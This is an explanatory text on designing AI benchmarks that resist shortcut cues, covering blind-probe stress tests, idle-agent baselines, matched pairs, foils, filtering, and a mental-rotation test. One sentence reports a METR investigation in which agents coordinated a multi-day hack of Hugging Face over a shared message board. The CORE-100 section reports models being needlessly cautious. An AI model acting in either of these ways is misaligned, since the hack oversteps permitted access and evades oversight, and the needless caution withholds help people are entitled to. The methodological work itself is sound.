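s(x) = the probability that the model trained without *x*'s fold assigns to the right answer, given only the text

On a two-option question, guessing would produce a score near 0.5, while a score of 0.95 means the model gave the right answer a very high probability without seeing the picture. A designer can use these scores to decide which questions to inspect first, but not to identify the cue. Brown and colleagues later use them to decide which questions to remove.

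The gain from training was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, 13.1 on CV-Bench and about zero on MMMU. These figures replace the larger gains of 31.4, 33.3 and 8.6 points in the paper's first version.

MMMU showed little gain in the stress test, even though GPT-4o could answer about half of its multiple-choice questions blind. Many MMMU questions ask about subjects such as medicine or history, and a language model can answer some of them from its earlier training. Training on the other questions in the test adds little to that knowledge. VSI-Bench has the opposite problem, because its questions follow templates and a model can predict the answers after training on enough of them. An untrained model's blind score would not reveal this, so finding both problems requires both the blind score and the gain.

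Training the language model takes about 20 minutes on four powerful graphics processors, and the result is hard to interpret. Brown and colleagues offer a second version that uses a *random forest*, which combines the answers of many decision trees that each sort the items by simple tests of their features. The designer has to choose the features, such as the objects named, the length of the question or how often each option was right in the training folds. This works well for questions made from templates but is impractical for varied questions like MMMU's. The forest runs in minutes or less on an ordinary processor, and the designer can see which features it relied on.

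For example, the forest scored 61.4 on VSI-Bench's questions about object size, on a scale that gives credit for close estimates, while always giving a frequent answer scored 29.9. One feature, the average size of that kind of object in the training folds, accounted for nearly all of the forest's predictive power. Dishwashers in the benchmark averaged 90.4 centimetres with a standard deviation of only 3.4, so a model could estimate their size well without looking at the video. Guessing the average works badly for ceiling lights, which averaged 71.8 centimetres with a standard deviation of 55.8.

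Other cues came from accidental patterns in the right answers. In CV-Bench, books were nearly always the closer object. In VSI-Bench questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, the clock came fourth in all 50 right answers that included one. An item writer who checked these questions one at a time could miss both patterns.

### False alarms and disagreements between probes

A stress test can overstate the problem if information about the right answers reaches the probe by mistake. One feature in Brown and colleagues' list for CV-Bench was the share of training questions about a pair of objects that had the same right answer as the question being tested. Suppose the books were closer than the lamp in nine of ten training questions. The feature would equal 0.9 for a new question where the books are closer and 0.1 for one where the lamp is closer. Calculating it requires the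 new question's answer, and a value of 0.1 indicates to the forest that the less common answer is right, so Brown and colleagues excluded this feature from the forest's reported scores.

This mistake, called *label leakage*, is easy to make when the features are summaries of earlier answers. To check for it, the designer can change the recorded answer to a held-out question, recalculate that question's features, and confirm that none of them changed.

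Items that share a scene cause a subtler leak. If one question asks how far the sofa is from the piano and another asks whether the sofa or the door is closer to the piano, the answer to the first helps with the second. If questions are assigned to folds at random, the probe may be trained on one and tested on the other. It would then seem to have found a general pattern when it had learned a fact about one room. Keeping all questions about a scene in the same fold prevents this. The same applies to questions about one text or versions of one puzzle.

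Even without leaks, the results depend on the probe. Brown and colleagues compared the 200 VSI-Bench questions ranked most biased by the language model with the 1,000 ranked most biased by the random forest. The lists shared only 68 questions, compared with about 40 expected by chance. The language model's list consisted mainly of questions about counting and order of appearance. It included almost none about object size, which made up nearly a third of the forest's list. Part of the difference may come from the ranking method, since the language model's list was ordered by how much training had raised the bias score and the forest's by the score itself. But replacing one language model with another of similar size also changed about 40 percent of the top 1,000, while changing the forest's settings made little difference.

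The bias scores are therefore better evidence about a whole benchmark, or a type of question, than about a single item. A designer can reasonably conclude from them that VSI-Bench's size questions are predictable. But a low score for question 312 does not show that the question is sound, because another probe might well have answered it.

### What partial-input tests miss

If no probe beats guessing, the designer has learned only that these probes found nothing. Chandak and colleagues put this in terms of *total variation distance*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let P be the distribution of right options and Q that of wrong ones, and suppose a solver sees one option at a time, right half of the time, and has to say which kind it is. The best possible accuracy is

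½ + ½ TV(P, Q), where TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance between P and Q, the distributions of right and wrong options, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Nobody knows P and Q for real test questions, so the distance has to be estimated with a classifier, which may miss differences that a better one would find. Its accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what is exploitable, and the bound rises as models improve. An unchanged benchmark that passed with 2019 classifiers may fail with today's.

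Feng and colleagues raised a different objection, which better probes cannot meet. A partial-input test can find only cues that lie within the part it keeps. To make the point, they altered SNLI by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The two words together determined the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | follows | neutral | contradicts |
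| Premise has C | contradicts | follows | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradicts | follows |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so no single word predicts the label. A probe that reads only the hypotheses or only the premises therefore can't use the code words. But a model with both sentences can look up the answer in the table without understanding either of them.

That dataset was artificial, so Feng and colleagues looked for something similar in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only probe, a stronger model than those of 2018, scored 70.1 percent. When they gave it one word from the premise, the last noun, the score rose to 74.6 percent. The extra word let it solve about 15 percent of the items it had previously failed. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", which the first probe wrongly labeled as following from the premise. With the word "camera"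 added, the probe correctly labeled it a contradiction. The most similar training examples described children smiling at cameras.

Feng and colleagues count this as a cue because "camera" seems useless to a person. But people tend to smile at cameras, so the word is arguably weak but genuine evidence about the scene. Either way, the probe was not given the information that this boy was smiling, and a hypothesis-only test would have classified the item as hard. Designers can run the same kind of test by restoring small pieces of what they removed, such as a single word of the premise or a list of the objects in a picture, as long as those pieces are not enough to perform the intended operation.

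VQA-CP v2, a dataset of questions about pictures, was built against one known cue. The most common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, so a model that learned to answer by question type does badly. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* that a model could still pass by using another shortcut. They built several test sets that each changed a different pattern, and methods designed against particular shortcuts did not do well across all of them.

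### Agents that do nothing

Many evaluations now ask an AI agent to carry out a task, such as fixing a program, and score the files it leaves behind. These tasks may have no question or picture to hide, but the designer can still measure the score that requires no ability by running an agent that ends the session immediately or submits the starter files unchanged. For example, if a bug-fixing task is scored by the share of ten tests that pass, and eight already pass with the starter files, an agent that does nothing scores 80 percent.

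Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) came across this baseline by accident in *ArchEval*, which has agents design parts of computer hardware. It divides each design's performance by that of a reference design, so 1.0 means a tie. In the setting where agents could not test their designs before submitting, Wang and colleagues compared the final files from six programming tasks with the starter files byte by byte. On two of the six, the agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash had submitted the starter file unchanged.

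Those two submissions scored 0.68 and 0.92, which provides an unplanned measurement of how the starter file scores when left unchanged. On the first task, predicting which way a program will branch, the other three agents scored between 0.99 and 1.03, well above the starter. On the second, which concerned what a processor keeps in its cache and what it fetches in advance, the agent running GPT-5.5 scored 0.93. That is only 0.01 above the starter, so there is almost no sign that the agent improved on the file it was given, although each figure comes from a single run. Without the starter's score, 0.93 would have suggested a design nearly as good as the reference.

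The starter's 0.92 was also slightly above the median of 0.90 for Gemini 3.5 Flash's valid designs in that setting. A reader who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had done no work on that submission. Running an idle agent on every task before release takes very little effort, and designers can publish its score next to the others, as they would publish chance level for a multiple-choice test.

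However, testing with an idle agent does not reveal whether other agents will take unsanctioned actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI agents used a shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

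## Removing cues from items and answer options

A designer who has found a cue can rebuild the items so that the cue carries no information, change the answer options, reword whatever gives the answer away, or delete the affected items. These repairs are worth considering in that order. Rebuilding takes the most work per item but also neutralises cues that nobody has found. Deletion takes the least work and has the worst side effects.

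### Matched pairs

The most thorough way to rebuild a test is to write *matched pairs*, in which two items share their cues but have different right answers. Brown and colleagues cite VQA v2, a dataset that pairs each question with complementary images that lead to different answers. They also mention Winoground, a test of how models combine words and images, as a benchmark whose designers tried to prevent shortcuts from the start. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place their pairs in a tradition that includes *contrast sets*, test items with small edits that change the right answer.

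Pairs work best when the designer gives credit only if both answers are right. Suppose there are two options, and each is right for one item of the pair. A solver that guesses at random has a ½ chance on each item, so it gets both right ¼ of the time. A solver that uses only the cue the items share gives the same answer to both, so it always gets one wrong and earns no credit.

| Solver | Items right | Pairs right |
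|---|---|---|
| Performs the operation on every pair | 100% | 100% |
| Performs it on half the pairs and guesses on the rest | 75% | 62.5% |
| Performs it on half the pairs and follows the cue on the rest | 75% | 50% |
| Guesses on every pair | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the cue on every pair | 50% | 0% |

A solver that relies on the cue can score above zero only by answering inconsistently. If it picks the first option with probability *q* each time, it answers both items in a pair correctly with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most a quarter.

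With *k* options, a guesser gets both items in a pair right 1/*k*² of the time, or 6.25 percent of the time when there are four options. The cue-only ceiling for single items stays at 50 percent however many options there are, because each value of the shared cue goes with only two right answers, and a solver that has learned which two can get half the items right. Lowering the ceiling to 25 percent on a four-option test requires sets of four matched items in which each option is right once.

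The model should see the two items in separate conversations. If it sees them together, it may infer that their answers differ, and guessing would then get both items right in half the pairs instead of a quarter.

Balancing cues across the whole test takes less work than writing matched pairs. The designer makes each known cue point to the wrong answer as often as the right one, for example by making the longer option correct on half of the two-option items. This handles only the cues the designer has listed, and cues that work together must be balanced jointly. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of items in most tests. A matched pair holds all the shared features constant, whether or not anyone has thought of them, but it can't control the edit that separates the two items. If the writers always made the second item by adding the word "only", that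 word would reveal the answer.

### Tests with one kind of right answer

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question is a *cue-conflict item*, in which a cue suggests one answer but the reasoning the item is meant to test leads to another. Here the short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Such items are useful because a model that follows the cue gets them wrong.

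But a test made up entirely of such items has its own cue. If driving is always right, a model that always recommends driving gets full marks. Li and colleagues therefore add a version of each question without the hidden requirement. Someone going to the same car wash to buy a gift card should walk, so a model that always recommends driving gets that version wrong.

Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs about everyday decisions. The two versions usually differ by a word or two, as when a couch that somebody has to move becomes a lamp. Let *p*_A be the rate at which a model chooses the cautious action (such as driving) when the requirement applies, and *p*_R the rate at which it does so when the requirement is gone. A one-sided test reports only *p*_A. The balanced accuracy over both versions is

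½ (*p*_A + 1 − *p*_R)

and the one-sided score exceeds it by

½ (*p*_R − (1 − *p*_A))

A one-sided test overrates a model by half the difference between its rate of unnecessary caution and its rate of missed requirements. It therefore overrates any model that is needlessly cautious more often than it misses a requirement, which was true of all ten models that Li and colleagues tested. The table shows five of them.

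| Solver | Cautious when necessary | Cautious when unnecessary | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 94% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 71% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the one-sided score and fourth on balanced accuracy. It gave mostly cautious answers to both versions of 19 scenarios, and a one-sided test would have counted all 19 as successes. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the benchmark's scenarios were selected using the same ratings.

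One-sided tests can also miss the harm done by a supposed improvement. In one experiment, the prompt told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most salient resource or place in the question was unavailable. Its accuracy barely changed on questions where the requirement applied, so the prompt would have looked harmless on a one-sided test. But the model's rate of unnecessary caution rose by 31 percentage points.

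Good pairs take a lot of work to make. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate scenarios, each in four versions, because they also wanted versions with an added hint and with an added irrelevant detail. Five people judged every version, about 2,800 judgements in total, and auditors then compared the paired versions side by side. Only 100 scenarios were kept. The same group had made an earlier, larger set without this work. Its paired versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs were close enough to meet the standard the group later set for CORE-100.

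### Foils

In a multiple-choice test, the foils (wrong options) determine how much of the intended operation a solver must perform. A solver can rule out a foil that is wrong in several ways by noticing any one of them. Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT Benchmark*, built 6,000 visual puzzles in which each foil is meant to break exactly one condition. In the maze puzzles, one foil shows a path that crosses a wall, another shows a path with a gap, and another shows a path that ends at the wrong exit. A solver that checks only whether the path is continuous will accept the path through the wall. The foils a model chooses also indicate which condition it fails to check.

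Making each foil differ from the correct answer in only one attribute can create a new cue. TACIT's pattern puzzles build foils this way, changing an attribute such as shape, colour, rotation or the number of shapes. Suppose the correct tile has two red circles. One foil has two blue circles, another has two red squares, another has three red circles, and the last has two red circles at the wrong angle. Red, circles, the number two and the correct angle each appear in four of the five options. A solver can find the correct tile without looking at the puzzle by picking the most common value of each attribute.

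Crossing the attributes works better. If the four options are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, each colour and each shape appears twice, so no option stands out. However, one foil now breaks two conditions, which makes it easier to reject. An options-only test will show whether the arrangement has worked.

Foils can also be placed inside the image. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) generated grids of coloured shapes with questions such as how many red squares are left of the blue circle. A solver might ignore "left of" and count all the red squares, a shortcut known as "bag of words" because it treats the question as an unordered collection of words. The researchers made two parallel datasets. In one, all the red squares are in the correct region, so the shortcut always gives the right answer. In the other, the generator adds red squares outside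 that region, which lowers the shortcut's accuracy to 36 percent.

Questions with several conditions need more careful placement. If a question asks for red squares left of the blue circle and above the green triangle, a red square that meets neither condition will not catch a solver that checks only one. For each condition *k*, the generator finds the region

C_k = (the places that meet all the other conditions) minus (the places that meet condition *k*)

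and puts a red square there if there is room. A solver that skips condition *k* will then count at least one square too many. In one group of crowded grids with two conditions, ignoring either condition gave the right answer only 16 to 17 percent of the time.

Belsare and colleagues also trained a model on the dataset where the shortcut always works and tested it on the other dataset. Its overall score fell from 100 percent to 49 percent. On counting questions about position, it scored at most 6 percent in crowded grids and at most 36 percent in sparse ones. On yes-or-no questions about position in the sparse grids, it still scored between 46 and 62 percent, which is about chance. Foils cannot push a solver below chance on a balanced yes-or-no question, so the shortcut is much easier to detect with counting questions.

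The added squares also create a cue. In one group of questions, the shape asked about was the most common one in the grid 99 percent of the time. Belsare and colleagues argue that this is harmless because a solver that counts the most common shape will count too many. That is true, but a solver could still learn that the total is never the right count, which narrows the choice when there are only two or three shapes to count. Leaving the added squares out of some grids would prevent this.

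Changing the order of the options may not be enough to remove cues from an existing test, though designers sometimes hope it will be. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open language models the options from six benchmarks without the questions. Shuffling the options had almost no effect, with average accuracy on one science benchmark moving from 38.37 to 38.19 percent. Replacing the wrong options with wrong answers to other questions had a large effect, lowering the accuracy of Qwen2-72B, an Alibaba model, from 48.8 to 35.3 percent on MMLU.

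Options-only accuracy can fall when wrong options are replaced with ones borrowed from other questions. One paper attributes this to contamination, since a model may recognise the original set of options and recall which was right. It reports that training a small model on 15 MMLU subjects raised its options-only accuracy from 30.8 to 63.1 percent on those subjects and from 27.7 to 36.5 percent on 15 others. Memory evidently accounts for most of the first rise, but the smaller rise on the other subjects may reflect a more general cue. Accuracy would also fall if the original wrong options were variations on the right answer, because replacing them removes the resemblance between the options. Under either explanation, borrowed options are a poor permanent fix because they are often easy to rule out once the solver can see the question.

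### Labels and free answers

The option letters can also carry a cue. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) demonstrates this with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and a right answer chosen at random. No knowledge could help, so a model should score 25 percent. Before each question, the prompt showed five worked examples. In most runs, the right answer was in the same position in the examples as in the test question.

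Several models scored above 95 percent in the median run. Some reasoned openly that the earlier answers had all been in the same position, while others used the pattern without mentioning it. No model averaged below 40 percent.

Nowak and colleagues replace the option letters with identical dashes and have the model write out its chosen answer in full. A small language model then matches that answer to the option closest in meaning. On NonsenseQA, this brought several models' scores close to 25 percent and lowered every model's median score by 12.5 to 52 points, though some models still scored about 50 percent. The change adds about 3 percent to the computing time and needs no new items.

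They also tested the method on five real benchmarks with 13 open models, moving the correct answer to different positions to measure how much each model's accuracy varied. The variance fell to about a third on average, but it hardly changed on MMLU-Pro. Part of the average improvement comes from counteracting worked examples that the experimenters had arranged to reveal the answer's position. A designer can prevent this cue by shuffling the options in each example separately. On the one benchmark where they left the examples unchanged, the variance fell by about half. Dashes don't remove cues in the wording of the options.

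Removing the options gets rid of both kinds of cue and the chance of guessing right from a short list, but it makes grading harder. In one of TACIT's two tracks, the model draws its solution and a program checks it. For a maze, the program checks that the drawn path starts and ends in the right places and never crosses a wall, so any valid path counts. For puzzles about solid shapes, the drawing's similarity to the reference image must be at least 0.99999, where 1 is identical. A model could work out the right shape and still fail because it drew a line slightly too thick.

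For many questions, no program can check a free-form answer, and some answers have no single correct wording. Designers then often use another language model as the judge, which can bring back the problem they were trying to solve. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the right answer and the response. When it was also given a note on the hidden requirement, with the same note used for both versions in a pair, it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to the versions without the requirement. Each version in a pair therefore needs its own grading instructions.

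### Rewording the options

The owner of an existing multiple-choice test may prefer to keep the questions and edit whatever gives the answer away. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MedQA-MM* with six sets of questions about medical images, totaling 7,706 questions. In one set, MedThinkVQA, which has five options per question, the right answer was longer than every other option 38.5 percent of the time. A small language model trained on the options without the questions or images scored 57.8 percent on that set and 38.1 percent across all six, where guessing would give about 22 percent. Its input also included the set each item came from and facts such as the length of each option.

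To find out whether models use such cues, Wang and colleagues compared original items with reworded copies. They dealt with three patterns:

- The right answer was the longest option. They lengthened one or two foils in 306 items.
- The right answer was the only option to mention something like a location, direction or source. They edited the options of 101 items so that it no longer stood out.
- A foil was implausible because of a word such as "only", "never" or "all". They reworded the foils in 101 items.

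GPT-5.4 drafted the edits, and the researchers kept those that left the medical point and the right answer unchanged. They then ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version. Average accuracy fell by 6.58 points after the length edits, 4.77 after the location edits and 3.50 after the edits to absolute words.

A fall in accuracy could mean that editing had made the items harder to understand. To test this, Wang and colleagues checked which wrong options models chose. After the length edits, models chose the lengthened foils 9.47 points more often and the untouched foils 2.87 points less often. General confusion would have spread the errors across both kinds of foil. The researchers also tried the reverse edit, shortening the right answer and leaving the foils alone. Models that saw only the options then chose the right answer 6.79 points less often. In 21 items whose text this edit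 left unchanged, the difference was close to zero.

These results are good evidence that length affects the models' choices, although a longer wrong option may also be more specific and so more believable. But the 6.58-point drop overstates how much the cue had been helping. The longest option was always right in the original items and always wrong in the edited ones, so the edits replaced a useful cue with a misleading one. Scores would probably have dropped less if the right answer had been the longest about as often as chance predicts.

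The effect also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 lost only 1.8 points on the length edits, which is within the margin of error, while the small model Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7. If that pattern holds elsewhere, wording cues make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

Rewording takes less work than writing new pairs, but it needs somebody who knows the subject. Of 375 items chosen for the length edits, 306 could be safely edited. Reviewers judged 142 of a sample of 150 reworded items of all three kinds medically valid. An error rate of about 5 percent may be tolerable in an experiment on cues, but it is high for a medical benchmark.

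### Filtering

The remaining repair is to delete items where the cue points to the right answer. In the invented test of 100 items where the longer option is right 70 times, deleting 40 of those 70 leaves 30 items where the longer option is right and 30 where the shorter one is. Length then no longer helps, but the test has lost 40 percent of its items. Deleting 50 would be too many, since the shorter option would then be right on 30 of the remaining 50 items.

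Filtering methods usually remove items in batches and check the remaining items after each batch. The best-known method is AFLite, which its developers used to build WinoGrande, a large set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. Brown and colleagues describe how AFLite trains classifiers on some parts of the data, uses them to predict the answers in the rest, drops the items whose answers they predict most reliably, and repeats. AFLite's developers found that repeated filtering worked better than a single pass.

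Brown and colleagues adapted the loop for tests with pictures or videos and called it *iterative bias pruning*. It uses the bias scores from their Test-set Stress-Test. The designer sets a batch size, a limit on the total number of deletions, and a score low enough to be acceptable. Then the procedure runs as follows:

1. Calculate the bias score of every remaining question.
2. Stop if no score is above the acceptable level.
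3. Otherwise, delete the batch of questions with the highest scores.
4. Return to step 1, unless the deletions have reached the limit.

AFLite's classifiers usually see the whole item, so an item whose answer they predict reliably may contain a cue or may just be easy. AFLite deletes it in either case. Iterative bias pruning withholds the picture from its probe, so the questions it deletes are less likely to have been sound.

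The same group's most effective filter was manual. To make VSI-Bench-Debiased, a reduced version of the video benchmark VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each type of question, based on statistics of the answers. One rule concerned objects whose size was close to the average for their kind. The rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54 percent. The table shows how this changed the scores of a video model that the group had trained on similar questions.

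| | Original test | After the hand-written filters | After random removal of 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with video | 57.1 | 48.7 | |
| Score without video | 44.7 | 32.0 | |
| Difference | 12.4 | 16.7 | 12.4 on average |

The score without the video was expected to fall, because the filters targeted questions a model could answer without it. The difference between the scores with and without the video is more informative because it measures how much the video contributes. The filters increased this difference by 4.3 points. When Brown and colleagues instead deleted the same share of questions at random, repeating this ten times, the difference stayed the same on average. The improvement therefore came from the choice of questions, not from the smaller test.

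For Cambrian-S, a model specialised in spatial reasoning about video, the difference grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points. It changed much less for five other models, by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. The two models that changed most also had the highest scores without video on the original test, so those scores had the most room to fall.

Automatic pruning did less well. Removing 54 percent of the questions, selected within each question type, raised the difference for the first model to between 14.1 and 14.7. A milder version that removed 19.5 percent left it at 12.4, about the same as random removal. On MMMU, where the probe had learned little, deleting 100 of 900 questions changed the difference from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range that random deletions produced.

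### Side effects of filtering

Deleting the most predictable questions changes what the test covers. VSI-Bench sorts its questions about relative direction by difficulty, and the filters removed 86 percent of the medium ones and 2 percent of the easy ones. The easy ones rose from 4 to 9 percent of the test. A model's overall score could change even if its accuracy on every type of question stayed the same. Brown and colleagues therefore released the filtered set as a separate test and advise against treating it as a replacement for the original. Designers can also delete the same share of each type, or report each type's score separately.

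Filtering can also create new cues. If a designer deletes most of the counting questions whose answer is "2", a solver may learn to avoid "2". The remedy is to rerun the partial-input tests on the remaining questions, which Brown and colleagues recommend but did not do for VSI-Bench-Debiased. Their trained model still scored 32.0 on it without the video, up from 20.3 before training, so the filtered test still contains patterns a model can learn.

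A more serious objection is that a filter selects items that are hard for whichever model did the filtering. HellaSwag replaced machine-written wrong endings that the classifiers of the time could easily reject. Years later, Cao and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter model could pick the right ending 74.9 percent of the time from the options alone. Contamination may explain some of this accuracy, but newer models can evidently reject wrong endings that the older classifiers could not.

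Cao and colleagues propose a filter that has a different form of this problem, because it uses the models under test. Each model sees an item's options in four shuffled orders, without the question. If it picks the right answer at least twice, the filter deletes the item. Average scores on HellaSwag fell by 22.8 points after filtering, and Cao and colleagues take this drop as a sign of how much the cues had inflated the scores.

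Luck could produce much of the same effect. A model that guesses among four options will be right at least twice in four tries on about 26 percent of items, so the filter would remove that share of sound items. If 17 models guessed independently, fewer than 1 in 100 sound items would remain. Real models make similar guesses to one another, so the actual losses are smaller, but one of the six benchmarks had too few items left to use. The filter also removes items that the tested models happen to guess correctly, which lowers their scores whether or not the items contain a cue. Filtering with models that are not under test would avoid this, and removing items at random would show how much of the fall in scores came from the choice of items.

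MedQA-MM shows how very aggressive selection can create a new cue. After rewording and filtering, Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 questions, or 22.6 percent of the candidates. Models given the text without the image scored 5.2 percent on them, far below the 20 to 26 percent expected from guessing on the source sets. A score that low means the text now points to wrong answers, which is itself a cue. On a five-option question, a solver could rule out the text-only model's choice, guess among the other four, and score about 24 percent. Models given the image and the full text scored 26.6 percent. They scored slightly higher, 28.5 percent, with the image and the options but not the question, as one would expect if the selection favoured questions with misleading text.

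Faulty items also survive this kind of filter, since no model can answer them reliably. In a sample of 70 errors that models made on MedQA-MM, Wang and colleagues attributed 29 to problems with the item or its data, more than to any other single cause, and 15 to failures to understand the image. Before releasing a filtered test, the designer should therefore have an expert answer a sample of the surviving items with all the information present.

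## Building a test of mental rotation

Mental rotation is the ability to imagine how an object would look if someone turned it. Psychologists have tested it since 1971, but a later version of the test let people answer many of the questions without rotating anything. Designers of a test for models can borrow from both versions.

### Why the foils are mirror images

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of unfamiliar figures built from cubes. In some pairs, both drawings showed the same figure from different angles. In the others, one drawing showed the figure's mirror image, also turned. People had to decide whether the two figures were the same, and for matching pairs the time they took rose in a straight line with the angle between the drawings:

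T(θ) = a + bθ

Here θ is the angle, *b* is the extra time per degree and *a* is the time needed when the angle is zero. Jost and Jansen (2021), in *Manual training of mental rotation performance*, explain that *a* covers seeing the figures and choosing a response, separately from the rotation itself. The usual interpretation of the slope, *b*, is that people turn one figure in their minds until it lines up with the other.

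Every foil was a mirror image because a figure and its mirror image have the same number of cubes, the same arm lengths and the same angles between the arms. A solver who compares the drawings part by part will find no difference unless they keep track of left and right. A structure foil has a different shape, so a solver can reject it by noticing, for example, that its two end arms are parallel when the target's are at right angles.

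Mirror foils still do not make rotation logically necessary. Suppose a figure is a chain of three arms that point in directions **u**, **v** and **w**, not all in one plane. The number

h = **u** · (**v** × **w**)

is positive for one of the two mirror forms and negative for the other, and turning the figure does not change it. A solver that had worked out the three directions from each drawing could compare the signs without turning anything, much as models can solve some grid puzzles from coordinates. Success with mirror foils is therefore good evidence that a solver can tell a figure from its mirror image after a turn. It takes further evidence to show that the solver does this by rotating, and in 1971 the straight line supplied it.

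The choice of foil can determine whether people show signs of mental rotation. In *Visual expertise for aerial- and ground-views of houses*, Skog, Schofield and Meese (2025) asked 24 people to compare pairs of capital letters that differed in orientation by up to 180 degrees. Two experiments used the same six letters and the same angles but different foils. When the foil was a different letter, such as L instead of P, people were nearly always right and showed no sign of rotation. When the foil was the same letter in mirror image, their performance depended on the angle.

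Skog and colleagues again found no evidence of rotation when they used realistic pictures, asking people to match street-level photographs of houses with aerial ones. The foils were other houses, which differed in features such as the shape of the roof.

### What structure foils do to a score

In 1978 Steven Vandenberg and Allan Kuse turned the task into a paper test. Each of its 20 items shows a target and four options, two of which match the target. People get three minutes for each half of the test, and an item counts only if they mark both matching options. In 10 of the items the wrong options are mirror images of the target, and in the other 10 they are objects with a different structure.

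There are six ways to choose two options from four, so a guesser expects 20/6, or about 3.3 items right. Now imagine someone who rejects every structure foil but can only guess on the mirror items. That person expects

10 + 10/6 ≈ 11.7

out of 20 without rotating anything. This is a calculation, not a finding about real people, but real averages are close to it. Two studies published together in 2018 gave the test to 47 undergraduates, who averaged 12.1, and to 50 chemistry students, who averaged 10.8. The total score therefore cannot show whether a typical student rotated the figures. Separate scores for the two kinds of item are much more informative.

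| | Structure-foil items, out of 10 | Mirror-foil items, out of 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated: rejects structure foils, guesses on the rest | 10 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| 47 undergraduates | 6.3 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| 50 chemistry students | 5.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |

The students did far better on mirror items than they would have by guessing, so as a group they were not using the hypothetical strategy. Some individuals may use something close to it. A 2006 analysis had found a group of otherwise low scorers who did well on items with structure foils.

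The 2018 research also recorded how people solved the items. The undergraduates thought aloud during the second half of the test, which was untimed for them, and described their strategies afterwards. Forty-three of the 47 reported rotating the figures, but participants used an average of about 1.9 strategies per item. Some counted cubes, and some described the turns from arm to arm. Thirteen used a "global-shape" strategy, rejecting options based on an overall feature such as whether the end arms were parallel. These thirteen tended to score higher, and some were among the best scorers, so the strategy is not used only by people who cannot rotate the figures.

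The chemistry students ranked their strategies after finishing the test, and the link between global shape and accuracy was weaker, just short of statistical significance. Even a significant correlation would not show that the strategy caused the higher scores. An earlier experiment gives some preliminary evidence that the strategy can improve performance, because people did better when all the foils were structure foils and they had learned the strategy beforehand.

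The students did only slightly better on structure items, which is surprising because those items allow a shortcut. The shared time limit may be part of the reason. Someone who solves a structure item in a few seconds has more time left for the mirror items, so the shortcut can also raise scores on items without one. Designers can avoid this by timing each item separately. For a language model, that means presenting one item per conversation, with the same limit on reasoning each time.

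### Making the items

To test the claim that a model can recognise an unfamiliar cube figure after any rotation and tell it from its mirror image, all the foils should be mirror images, except in a separate control set. The designer must also choose a layout, and the obvious one, a pair of figures that are either the same or different, has a drawback.

A figure cannot be rotated to match its mirror image, so a mirrored pair has no defined angle. Jost and Jansen note that many studies therefore analyse only the matching pairs, which discards half of the data, and that people may not need to rotate anything to answer "different". They use a layout with two base figures at the top, each the mirror image of the other, and a third figure below that is a rotated version of one of them. The solver has to say which one, so every item has an angle, measured from the matching base figure. In an earlier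 study with this layout, response times rose roughly linearly with the angle for all items, though more steeply when the correct answer was on the left.

A generator for such items could work as follows:

1. Build random chains of cubes that extend in all three dimensions.
2. Reflect each figure and compare the reflection with the original in all 24 orientations that a cube can take. Discard the figure if any of them match.
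3. Compare the figure with itself in the other 23 orientations, and discard it if any match.
4. Draw the figure and its mirror image at the top, and one of them below after a turn of 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees, either in the plane of the picture or in depth.
5. Make four versions of each item by swapping the two figures at the top and by changing which of them appears below.

Step 2 is necessary because some figures can be turned to match their mirror image, so an item that uses one has no right answer. The check is easy to make too weak. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, kept only figures that span all three axes and are not symmetric across the x-axis. That rule would let through a figure with three equal arms that meet at a corner. Reflecting it across the x-axis moves one arm, but a quarter turn then makes the reflection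 match the original.

Step 3 keeps the rotation angle unambiguous. If a figure looks the same after a half turn about an axis, turning it 135 degrees about that axis gives the same result as turning it 45 degrees the other way.

Rotations in depth need a separate score from rotations in the picture plane. A rotation in the picture plane only spins the drawing, so a solver can line up the two flat images without representing a solid object, whereas a rotation in depth hides some faces and reveals others.

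With 50 figures, four angles, two kinds of turn and four versions, the test has 1,600 items, or 400 per angle. For a score near 50 percent at one angle, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points if the items were independent, but it is somewhat larger because many items share a figure. The left option is correct half the time for every combination of figure, angle and kind of turn, so the cue-only ceiling for these cues, alone or combined, is 50 percent. The designer can score versions that differ only in the lower figure as matched pairs.

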